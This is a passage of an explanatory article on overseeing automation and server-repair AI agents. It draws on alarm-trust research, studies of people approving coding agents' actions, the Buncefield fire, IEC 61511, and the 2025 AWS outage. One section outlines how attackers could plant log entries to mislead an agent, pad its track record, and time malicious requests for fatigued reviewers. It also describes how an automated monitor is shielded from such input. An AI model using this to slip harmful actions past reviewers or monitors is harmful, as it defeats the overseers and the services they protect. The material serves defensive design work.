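| No aid | None | 0.82 s | No alarm |
| Perfect aid | 40 true alarms | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 true alarms, 32 false | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 true alarms, 32 misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Both faulty aids were right in 60 per cent of trials, but the one that gave false alarms did more harm, reducing both compliance and reliance. Students with that aid took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no aid, presumably because they checked the gauge after each alarm, and even after checking they agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Their joystick control also suffered while the alarm was silent, although they could safely have ignored the gauge then because their aid never missed a failure.

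Misses reduced only reliance, which is people's willingness to assume that all is well when the aid is silent. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95 per cent of the failures it missed, but they responded at once when it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the aid as a whole.

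The experiment's conditions were very different from those in a control room, with only eight students in each group and a failure in every second trial. Even the worst aid's alarms were true 56 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in the earlier example. The experiment measured speed and accuracy, not damage. Refinery managers may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one missed overflow, but they shouldn't assume that operators will respond to each alarm as if it were the only one.

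### Trust that matches what the automation can do

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. People's actions depend on trust, but also on how busy they are and how much effort a check takes. A person can therefore approve an agent's request without trusting the agent.

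Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust can be too high, as it was on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust can also be too low, as it was among the paper mill operators Lee and See mention, who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits.

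Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of incident. Suppose an agent's diagnosis is right 95 per cent of the time when a faulty release caused the incident and 60 per cent of the time when the network did, and that releases cause seven incidents in ten. The agent is right about 85 per cent of the time overall. An engineer who gives every diagnosis 85 per cent confidence will check the release diagnoses too much and the network diagnoses too little. The engineer's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, the quality of attaching to a particular function instead of the whole machine. They use resolution for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

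They also sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An on-call engineer usually knows most about performance. After the agent has made good repairs for a few months, the engineer knows its record but may never have checked which logs it reads.

### More automation, less practice

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how people's performance changes when a machine takes over more of their work. It ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. The stages of work were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given stage or took on later stages. The table gives average rank correlations, which can range from −1 to +1.

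| Measure | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the state of the system | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance but made recovery from a failure worse. This trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also help to choose or carry out an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. An agent that proposes a repair has already chosen the action, so it belongs to the second, riskier group even if an engineer must approve everything it does.

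The exact numbers should be treated with caution. Most of the participants were students, and not all of the six experiments tested recovery. The rankings showed whether a difference was statistically significant, but not how large it was. Jamieson and Skraaning, who retabulated some of the results for complex workplaces, question whether such a method can support any conclusions about performance.

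Lack of practice is one plausible reason for poor recovery. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which people whose routine work is automated become the machine's supervisors and lose the experience they need to step in when it fails. One AI user interviewed for the paper said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

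If an agent resolves half of a company's incidents, as Cognition's does at AngelList, an on-call engineer who used to handle 40 a year now handles 20, probably the harder ones. Approving the agent's repairs for the other 20 gives the engineer little practice at diagnosis, because the agent has already done it. The company could reserve some minor incidents for people, or replay old ones and have engineers write their own diagnosis before they open the agent's, but both take time that the agent was supposed to save.

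### How often people approve, and what they catch

The best evidence on human approval of agents' actions comes from coding agents, which run many of the same commands as agents that repair servers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 commercial systems that pause for permission and finds that most require it for each command or call.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

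Reviewers who approve 97 per cent of requests may still be careful, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. Testing what reviewers miss requires planting a bad request. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

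As a layer of protection, a reviewer like this would reduce the risk by a factor of only about 1.2, because 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands would still get through. Designers may claim a factor of ten for an operator's alarm on a fuel tank.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a second model that decides whether each action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0 per cent. The human testers had caught six of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. Combining the testers' decisions with the automated check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

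Anthropic was testing its own product and was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so engineers running their own company's servers may be more careful.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 60 per cent of the actions that overreached and allowed 94 per cent of the legitimate ones. They judged each case on its content. For example, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that the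 user was travelling.

In that study, more than a third of the requests were bad, and they were described in plain language. Anthropic's testers faced one bad request among dozens, and it was a computer command. Both differences probably matter, and an engineer who approves repairs is closer to the testers on both. Bad requests from an agent are rare, so people learn to approve them along with the good ones, much as the base rate problem with alarms teaches people to ignore the rare true alarm.

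People can also miss defects when they review an agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect into code that still passed the basic tests. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. At 10.8 minutes each, properly reviewing 30 repairs would take more than five hours.

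Reviewers may also relax over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so general leniency doesn't explain the change. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some relaxation.

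### Whether approval is worth keeping

The main argument for human approval is that people know things the agent doesn't, such as contracts and busy seasons that don't appear in telemetry. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier research in which people contributed context, preferences and expertise as well as corrections. Automated checks also make mistakes. Anthropic's check let through 17 per cent of the 52 cases in an earlier test, all real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and incident repair often involves such changes.

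People can also get better at review. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. Some of that gain may have come from practice alone. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

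Opposing evidence suggests that approval tends to become a formality, even among careful people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't.

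Many people eventually switch approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a command to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

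Asking people less often may not be enough to fix this. Yan also tested a version in which people set standing rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask" for anything that spends money. People who set rules received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent among people who decided on every request. Selection may explain part of the gap, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw no requests of that type. Participants felt about equally in control in both versions.

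Approval therefore seems most useful for a small number of consequential actions, when the engineer has several minutes and can check something besides the agent's summary. Engineers may think harder about approving a whole repair plan than about approving its 20 commands one at a time, judging by how often Claude Code's users reject plans. This is weak evidence, because a user can reject a plan over taste. There is little reason in the evidence to count an approval request as protection if it arrives every few minutes and shows only a command.

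*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that how closely practitioners monitor agents depends on perceived risk and trust, but also on time and fatigue. Those last two are unrelated to the agent's quality, so a manager who sees approvals speeding up can't tell from that alone whether the engineers have learned to trust the agent or are just tired.

### When an attacker chooses the occasion

An engineer who has seen four bad repairs in 400 can reasonably expect the next repair to have a 99% chance of being right, as long as the next incident resembles the earlier ones. Accidental faults usually resemble earlier ones closely enough. But an attacker who can write to the service's logs can design the next incident so that the agent makes a wrong repair that does as much damage as possible.

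Suppose an agent is wrong about 1 per cent of incidents. If attackers then cause one incident in 200 and mislead the agent in half of those, its overall error rate rises to about 1.25 per cent, which an engineer keeping careful score would hardly notice. The engineer's trust is still well calibrated on average, but it is far too high for the incidents that attackers cause, and the engineer may have no way to tell which those are. Before the first attack, the agent's record contains no information about such incidents.

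An attacker can even improve the agent's record beforehand by causing faults that it will repair correctly. Many faults are easy to cause from outside and easy to repair, such as a burst of traffic that calls for one more server. If a company gives its agent more authority after 100 correct repairs in a row, an attacker can cause some of the faults whose repairs count toward that total.

The attacker can also time a malicious request for when the reviewer is least alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends a reviewer five requests a day and one that sends 500, with a malicious request deep among the 500. Its results come from modelling, with no human reviewers, but Anthropic's test also suggests that waiting helps the attacker. If the test's figures held for real engineers, the chance of approval would be about 83 per cent at the start and about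 95 per cent after the fiftieth request, so most of the attacker's advantage would not depend on waiting.

A recent visible failure makes people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an attacker would do best to attack just after the agent has been right. The agent's explanation may not help the reviewer, since planted text can make a false diagnosis more convincing.

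An attacker can manipulate past performance more easily than the other two kinds of information that Lee and See describe. Knowledge of how the agent works is more reliable under attack, because an engineer can check which logs a diagnosis depends on, who can write to them, and the worst the proposed command could do. Whatever the agent's record, approving a restart of one of four web servers should require weaker evidence than approving the deletion of a database, because a restart could do much less harm.

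Anthropic designed its automated check along these lines. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the text the agent has read or the agent's reasons. A planted log entry therefore can't influence the check directly, and the agent can't persuade it. But if the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

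## The Buncefield fuel depot fire of 2005 and automatic shutdown

Some plant hazards develop too fast for a person to stop, or would do too much damage if the person failed, so engineers install automatic shutdowns that act without anyone's approval. A petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, Hertfordshire, had one, but on 11 December 2005 neither the shutdown nor the three alarms set at lower fuel levels worked.

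The official account is *Buncefield*, which the Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency) published in 2011 after the criminal trials had ended.

### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock

Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, began to receive unleaded petrol from a pipeline at 18:50 on Saturday. A gauge measured the level, and a screen in the control room displayed it. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while the tank went on filling.

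The tank had three alarms: one at a level the supervisors chose, a "high" alarm and a "high-high" alarm. All three used the gauge's reading, which stayed below every limit, so none sounded. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and it formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by alerted the staff, and at 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion killed nobody but injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

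A high-level switch with its own sensor sat above the alarms. If the floating lid inside the tank rose far enough to lift a weight, the switch was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm. Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate the lid rising. They then had to padlock the lever in the horizontal position, because the switch could not work if the lever dropped any lower.

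The maker, TAV Engineering, had not explained what the padlock was for. Staff at Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and they left it off. The lever had a lower position only because the same model could also detect low levels in other tanks. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

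The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once every 175 hours. Not every sticking was dangerous, but the usual assumption of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours was clearly far too optimistic for this gauge. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. Only some of them logged the fault, so the operations manager never learned how often it happened.

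The supervisors could not do a mass balance, the check that would have exposed the problem at Milford Haven, because they had no flow reading for this pipeline. They could only estimate the flow from how fast the tank was filling, which they read from the same gauge. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. They kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full. The clock was independent of the gauge, but they could not set it for the right time without knowing the flow.

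Supervisors also routinely let a tank fill until an alarm sounded. The alarms were meant to catch mistakes in filling, but supervisors normally used them to control it, so the stuck gauge disabled both the control and the alarms. The screen had a red "stop" button that nobody had ever connected. To stop this pipeline in an emergency, the supervisors had to telephone another terminal or get someone to a call point on the neighbouring site.

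Protection must therefore not share a sensor with the equipment whose failure it guards against. The official investigation board, quoted in Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*, wanted every such tank to have an automatic shut-off "fully independent of the tank gauging system".

Buncefield's switch already met that rule on paper. But Motherwell looked after both the switch and the gauge, and the depot kept poor records of faults in either. The Competent Authority says that each device's weakness made the depot depend more on the other, and that no manager looked at the two together. A separate sensor protects a tank only if someone regularly checks that it works. The courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

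### Separating control from protection

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Its first edition, IEC (2003), came out two years before the fire. The current set of documents, IEC (2026), still contains the second edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2017.

The standard distinguishes the safety instrumented system from the "basic process control system", which runs the plant from minute to minute. If the control system does not meet the standard, it must be separate enough that its faults can't disable the safety system. The two systems may not share a device whose failure would create the need for a shutdown, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, a shared level sensor that stuck at a low reading would keep the inlet valve open and also prevent the shutdown.

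The control system may still read the safety sensors, which is useful because a disagreement with its own sensors exposes a fault. With a second continuous gauge on Tank 912, the two readings would have differed by about 1.5 per cent of the tank's capacity within ten minutes of the first gauge sticking, more than two hours before the overflow. The first edition is much stricter about writing to the safety system. The control system may write only to selected values, and operators must not be able to change the safety system's program from their screens.

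The IEC standard also normally requires a manual stop that operators can use without the safety system's computer. Once the system has put the plant in a safe state, the plant must stay there until someone resets it, so the process can't restart itself as soon as a reading looks normal.

Each automatic protection has a safety integrity level, or SIL. A SIL 1 protection fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times when needed, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, requires a failure rate ten times lower. After the fire, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* made fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1 the benchmark for large petrol tanks.

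Under the 2003 edition, if a company wanted to use a general-purpose programmable controller at SIL 2 because of its good record elsewhere, an assessor had to confirm, among other things, that the system did not use artificial intelligence or reconfigure itself while running. An agent would have failed that test, but it could still have worked on the control side, where the standard allows designers to claim much less risk reduction.

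### Whether a person has time to act

The process safety time is the deadline for any protective response, human or automatic. According to EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a safety system should be able to respond quickly enough even under worst-case conditions.

At Buncefield, the tank overflowed 2 hours and 32 minutes after the gauge stuck. A supervisor who knew about the fault could easily have stopped the flow in that time. But an operator who relies on an alarm has only the time left after it sounds. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, defines this remaining time separately, as the time between reaching the trip point and reaching the design limit.

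Suppose a working alarm on the tank sounds when there is room for another 200 cubic metres. The tank overflows 22 minutes later at a flow of 550 cubic metres an hour, and 13 minutes later at 900. If a supervisor needs 15 minutes to notice the alarm, work out which pipeline is feeding the tank and telephone the other terminal, the alarm sounds in time only at the lower flow. An automatic valve that closes in three minutes is fast enough at both. Since designers have to plan for the higher flow, they need either the automatic valve or an earlier alarm.

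The second edition of IEC 61511 requires every safety function to bring the plant to a safe state within the process safety time. According to Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, the standard's committee was still discussing details of how to apply this requirement in late 2024.

### Why an operator counts for a factor of ten

Even an operator with plenty of time is usually credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. This is partly because most alarms reach the operator through the ordinary control system. The first edition limits the credit for that system to a factor below ten and notes that part of the system may have caused the problem. A Kenexis podcast episode discusses the same limit in the second edition, along with a limit of two items from the control system in any one accident scenario. The episode also warns that a controller with a "hot standby", a second controller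 ready to take over, does not count as redundant.

The other part of this layer is the operator, whose involvement makes its failure probability very difficult to calculate, as exida points out. The probability is no easier to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an operator misses fewer than 1 in 10 alarms of a certain kind, a plant would need 29 successful responses and no failures. To show fewer than 1 in 100, it would need 299, which would take about three centuries if the alarm sounded once a year.

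An agent can build such a record much faster. A company could replay 299 past incidents in a day and score the agent's response to each. The scores would be good evidence of how that version of the agent handles similar incidents, so the tenfold limit might reasonably rise for a narrow task. They would be weak evidence of how it handles new kinds of fault.

### The arithmetic of voting

A safety sensor may sit idle for years, so it can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. Engineers call a deliberate test for such hidden failures a proof test. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures and T the time between proof tests. Just after a test, the chance that the sensor has failed is close to zero, and just before the next it is about λT. The average is half of that. With one dangerous failure per million hours and a yearly test:

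one sensor: λT ÷ 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044, or 0.44 per cent

With two-out-of-three voting, the shutdown fails only if at least two sensors have failed. At time t after a test, each has failed with a probability of about λt. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of losing two sensors is about 3(λt)². Averaged over the year, this comes to:

two out of three: (λT)² = 0.00876² = 0.000077, or about 0.008 per cent

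Putting the yearly average of 0.44 per cent into the formula for pairs would give 0.006 per cent. That is too low because all three sensors go untested for the same length of time, so they are least reliable together, just before the next test.

This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Engineers use β for the share of dangerous failures that disable all the sensors at once, such as a wrong setting or a blocked pipe they all connect to. If β is 10 per cent:

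two out of three with common cause: ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT ÷ 2 = 0.000062 + 0.000438 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent

Voting now reduces failures about ninefold instead of 57-fold, and shared causes account for 88 per cent of the failures that remain. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help, because the second term would still be 0.044 per cent even with a hundred of them. Reducing β would help more, for instance by using sensors that work on different principles and having different people maintain them. Three switches like the one at Buncefield would probably all have lacked padlocks, which would have put β close to 100 per cent.

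The shutdown also depends on the valve. If the valve fails to close 2 per cent of the time, the whole shutdown fails about 2.4 per cent of the time with one sensor and 2.05 per cent with three. A company that wants a safer tank should therefore fit a second valve before it buys more sensors.

All these figures are for accidental failures, and β is no guide to what happens when an attacker can falsify all three readings.

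### Shutdowns that nobody needed

Sensors can also fail in the other direction and show a high level in a half-empty tank. Engineers call the resulting shutdown a spurious trip. It stops production, which can be expensive. Staff at Buncefield gave priority to two of the pipelines because they feared a financial penalty if the flow slowed or stopped. A spurious trip can also be dangerous, because restarting a plant is hard. At Milford Haven, the operators were trying to restart a compressor just before the explosion. IEC therefore requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips, and plants to analyse the cause of each one.

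Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading once in ten years, technicians repair a faulty sensor within a day, and 10 per cent of the false readings affect every sensor at once. Different voting arrangements then perform like this:

| Sensors that must report a high level | Fails when needed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.44% | One in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.046% | One in 5 years |
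| Both of two | 0.83% | One in 100 years |
| Any two of three | 0.050% | One in 100 years |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose between missing more real overflows and shutting the plant down needlessly more often. Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it is almost as safe as letting either of two sensors trigger a shutdown, and it causes needless shutdowns as rarely as requiring both to agree. Nearly all the needless shutdowns that remain come from faults that affect more than one sensor at once.

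### Bypasses and proof tests

Technicians sometimes have to switch off a protection to test or repair it, and it cannot work during this bypass. One day of bypass a year adds 0.27 percentage points to a sensor's average 0.44 per cent chance of failing when needed. By the first week of April 2004, people at Buncefield knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank, and technicians did not fit a new switch until 1 July, about 12 weeks later, or 23 per cent of a year. A neighbouring tank had no working switch for at least nine months.

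Under the first edition, a key lock or password must protect each bypass switch, and an alarm or a procedure must alert the operator that the protection is off. A bypass should leave alarms and the manual shutdown working. If a fault disables a protection that has no backup, the plant must go to a safe state or add other measures that reduce the risk at least as much until the repair is done. If technicians miss the repair deadline, the plant must take a specified safe action. The second edition expanded these rules. According to IEN Europe's *The World of Functional Safety Standards*, someone must now authorise and document every bypass, the system must signal it, and it must be as short as possible.

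A proof test follows a written procedure and covers the whole chain from the sensor to the valve. Technicians record how they found the equipment and how they left it. The second entry matters for Buncefield because the formula λT ÷ 2 assumes that the device works after each test. Suppose 1 test in 50 leaves the lever down. That adds 2 percentage points to the chance of failure, bringing it to about 2.4 per cent. Monthly tests would reduce the part given by the formula to 0.04 per cent but leave the other 2 points unchanged, since each test is another chance to make the same mistake.

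Any change to a safety system's logic requires a full proof test, unless a review and partial tests show that the change is correct.

### An independent check on an agent

The separation of control from protection applies well to agents. An agent that repairs servers belongs with the control system, because it constantly changes the service and can cause faults as well as fix them. A company therefore needs protection that works when the agent is wrong. That protection should use fixed logic and measurements independent of the telemetry the agent reads, and the agent should not have permission to change it or switch it off.

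For an online shop, three small programs on outside networks could each place a test order every minute. If orders from two of the three fail for three minutes in a row, a fixed script removes the agent's permission to change anything until an engineer restores it. The script runs under its own account and checks only whether orders went through, so a sentence planted in a log can't affect it.

This check would have common-cause failures of its own. If the payment company has an outage, all three test orders fail even though the agent has done nothing wrong. But a spurious trip does much less harm here than in a refinery, since the shop stays open and an engineer takes over the repairs. The company running the shop can therefore set the check to trip easily.

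The rules on bypasses and tests apply with little change. If an engineer switches the check off for a big sale, the agent should have read-only access until the check is back on, and the bypass should expire automatically after a few hours. Once a month, someone should deliberately make the test orders fail, see whether the agent loses its permissions, and then confirm that the check is active again.

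The check covers only one hazard. An agent could delete the backups or publish customer data while every test order succeeded. Automatic shutdowns in plants are limited in the same way, so engineers specify a separate safety function for each hazard they identify.

A second model that reads the same logs does not count as an independent layer, though it may still be useful as a reviewer. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each misdiagnose 10 per cent of incidents. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 per cent of incidents. If 30 per cent of each model's errors come from misleading logs that cause both to err, and the rest are independent, both are wrong in about 3.5 per cent (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.07²). The reviewer then reduces the risk about threefold instead of tenfold. Two copies of the same model would probably share even more errors, much like the controller and its hot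 standby. Giving the reviewer a different source of data should help more than giving it different instructions.

Process safety time applies directly to a disk that will be full in 30 minutes, because no harm occurs before then. It needs some adjustment for a faulty software release, which loses orders from the first minute, so no response can prevent all the harm. The company can instead set a deadline based on how much loss it will accept. If it tolerates 50 failed orders and loses five a minute, the whole response has to fit within ten minutes. An engineer asleep at home would probably miss that deadline, but an agent or an automatic script could meet it.

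### Software without a safe state

The largest difference lies in what happens after the trip. On a petrol tank, the overfill protection closes the inlet valve, and the petrol already inside can stay there for days. A web service is useful only while it runs, so shutting it down causes the very outage that the protection should prevent. Different faults also need different actions, and the right action for one can make another worse:

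| Fault | Action that usually helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | Return to the previous release | The new release has changed records that the old one can't read |
| Intruder on a server | Disconnect the server | It holds the only copy of today's orders |
| Disk nearly full | Stop writing to it | Customers pay for orders that nobody records |
| Too much traffic | Turn some customers away | The extra traffic is customers retrying failed payments |

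Plants are more complicated than the tank suggests. IEC asks designers to define a safe state for each safety function, rather than one for the whole plant, and to look for safe states that become dangerous in combination. For example, several vessels that relieve their pressure at the same time can overload the flare. Software can fail in a similar way. Restarting one of four web servers is usually harmless, but if four separate protections each restart a different server at the same moment, the shop will go offline.

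For an agent, the closest equivalent to closing the valve is removing its permission to make changes and leaving the service as it is. This works between repairs but can fail during one. If an agent has moved half of a database to a new disk, stopping there may leave the shop worse off than finishing. Before a company lets an agent take an action, it should therefore write down what state to leave the system in if the check trips partway through. For a server restart, the script can let the restart finish. For some database changes, there is no acceptable state to leave the system in, so an engineer should run those.

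## The AWS outage of October 2025, when automation acted on misleading health checks

Large web services already have automatic protections that resemble plant shutdowns. One common kind sends each server a small test request, called a health check, every few seconds and stops directing customers to any server that fails it. On 20 October 2025, this kind of automation took working servers out of service at AWS. The wider outage lasted fourteen and a half hours and, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), crippled the messaging service Signal for hours.

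### A database without an address

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS updates those records automatically. A program called the Planner writes lists of current addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the newest list into effect. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the one in force.

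Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor ran unusually slowly and kept retrying while its list went out of date. Another Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the clean-up deleted. This left the record for DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia empty at 11:48 p.m. The automation could not repair the record, and engineers took until 2:25 a.m. to restore everything.

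Problems continued after the repair because the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them, and its attempts to reconnect timed out before it could complete them. Engineers had no written procedure for this. They restricted incoming work, restarted parts of the system, and had it running again at 5:28 a.m. Customers could start new virtual servers again, but the system that sends each one its network settings now had a large backlog, so new servers had to wait for the settings they needed to communicate.

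### Working servers that failed their checks

A load balancer spreads requests across a group of servers. AWS's Network Load Balancer relies on a separate health check system, which that morning began to bring new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks failed although the machines were healthy, so the automation removed those machines from DNS. It put them back when the next check passed, then removed them again when another failed.

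All this switching overloaded the health check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered the automatic failover of whole availability zones, a much larger action. A zone is a separate part of an AWS region, and failover directs customers away from it by removing its address from DNS. This took working capacity out of service, and customers got connection errors wherever the remaining servers could not carry the load.

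AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They left it off until 2:09 p.m., after new servers were starting normally again. AWS had less protection against a real zone failure for those four and a half hours, but the engineers evidently thought this was a smaller risk than leaving failover on.

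The load balancer already had a form of voting. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot your Network Load Balancer*, several checkers test each server and decide its health by consensus. That protects against one faulty checker, but if a server has no network settings, every checker will probably fail to reach it. The zone failovers were less justified, because the automation treated delays in its own checks as a sign that the servers were unhealthy.

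*Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks* (Nolan, 2022) had described the general problem three years earlier. Health checks help when a few servers fail but can do harm when many do, because a failed check does not prove that the server is at fault. Nolan warns about the "killer health check", which makes automation replace every server that fails it. Something similar happened to Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' programs on demand. From 7:04 a.m., failed checks caused automation to terminate some of Lambda's internal servers while AWS was still struggling to start new ones, and Lambda did not have enough capacity again until 11:27. Terminating a working server takes longer to undo than removing it from a DNS list, because the server has to be replaced.

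For the load balancer, AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism", which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a zone failover. Health checks can still mislead the automation, but this limit on its authority reduces the damage it can do as a result.

### One hundred servers and a faulty check

Suppose an online shop has 100 servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second, and customers send 7,000 requests a second. The shop needs 70 servers and has 30 to spare. A faulty check then reports that 60 healthy servers have failed.

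Without a cap, the automation removes all 60. The other 40 can handle 4,000 requests a second, so 43 per cent of requests fail. The real result could be worse, since overloaded servers may fail health checks, and the automation would then remove those too. With a cap of 10 removals, 90 servers stay in service at 78 requests a second each, and customers notice nothing.

The cap looks less attractive when the check is right:

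| What has happened | Requests that fail without a cap | Requests that fail with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 healthy servers fail a faulty check | 43% | None |
| 5 servers are broken | None | None |
| 25 servers are broken | None | 17% |
| 60 servers are broken | 43% | 56% |

If 25 servers are broken, the capped automation removes 10. The other 15 remain among the 90 that receive customer requests, so one request in six fails until an engineer removes them. If 60 are broken, the cap matters less because the shop has too few working servers with or without it.

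Envoy, a program that routes traffic between services, has such a cap. By default it removes at most 10 per cent of the servers in a group, though it can always remove at least one, according to Rust Digger's *outlier detection.proto*, a copy of part of Envoy's source code. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, instead limits how fast it moves work off machines that seem unhealthy. By default it clears one every ten seconds, according to Huawei Cloud's *Node Eviction Rate*. At that rate the shop would fall below 70 servers after just over five minutes, which may not be enough time to wake an engineer.

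Kubernetes also limits removals when failures are widespread. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* gives the default threshold as 55 per cent of the machines in a zone. Beyond it, Kubernetes slows removals in large clusters and stops them in clusters of 50 machines or fewer. Similarly, AWS's own DNS service treats all servers as healthy if every one of them seems unhealthy. Both designs allow for the possibility that the check is wrong, or at least that removing more machines won't help.

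A cap also has to limit the total number of servers removed, not just the number removed in each run. If the shop's automation could remove 10 per cent of the remaining servers on every run, four runs would reduce 100 servers to 66, fewer than the shop needs. Setting a minimum number of servers in service would be safer, and that minimum could change with traffic. At night, with 3,000 requests a second, the shop could spare up to 70 servers instead of 30.

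### The redesign of Boeing's MCAS

Boeing had to limit its automation after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS software pushes the nose down when the aircraft meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the American aviation regulator's review, FAA (2020), the original version used a single angle sensor. If the sensor's reading stayed falsely high, MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilots released the electric trim switch they had used to correct the aircraft. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands added up until the pilots could not counter them with the control column.

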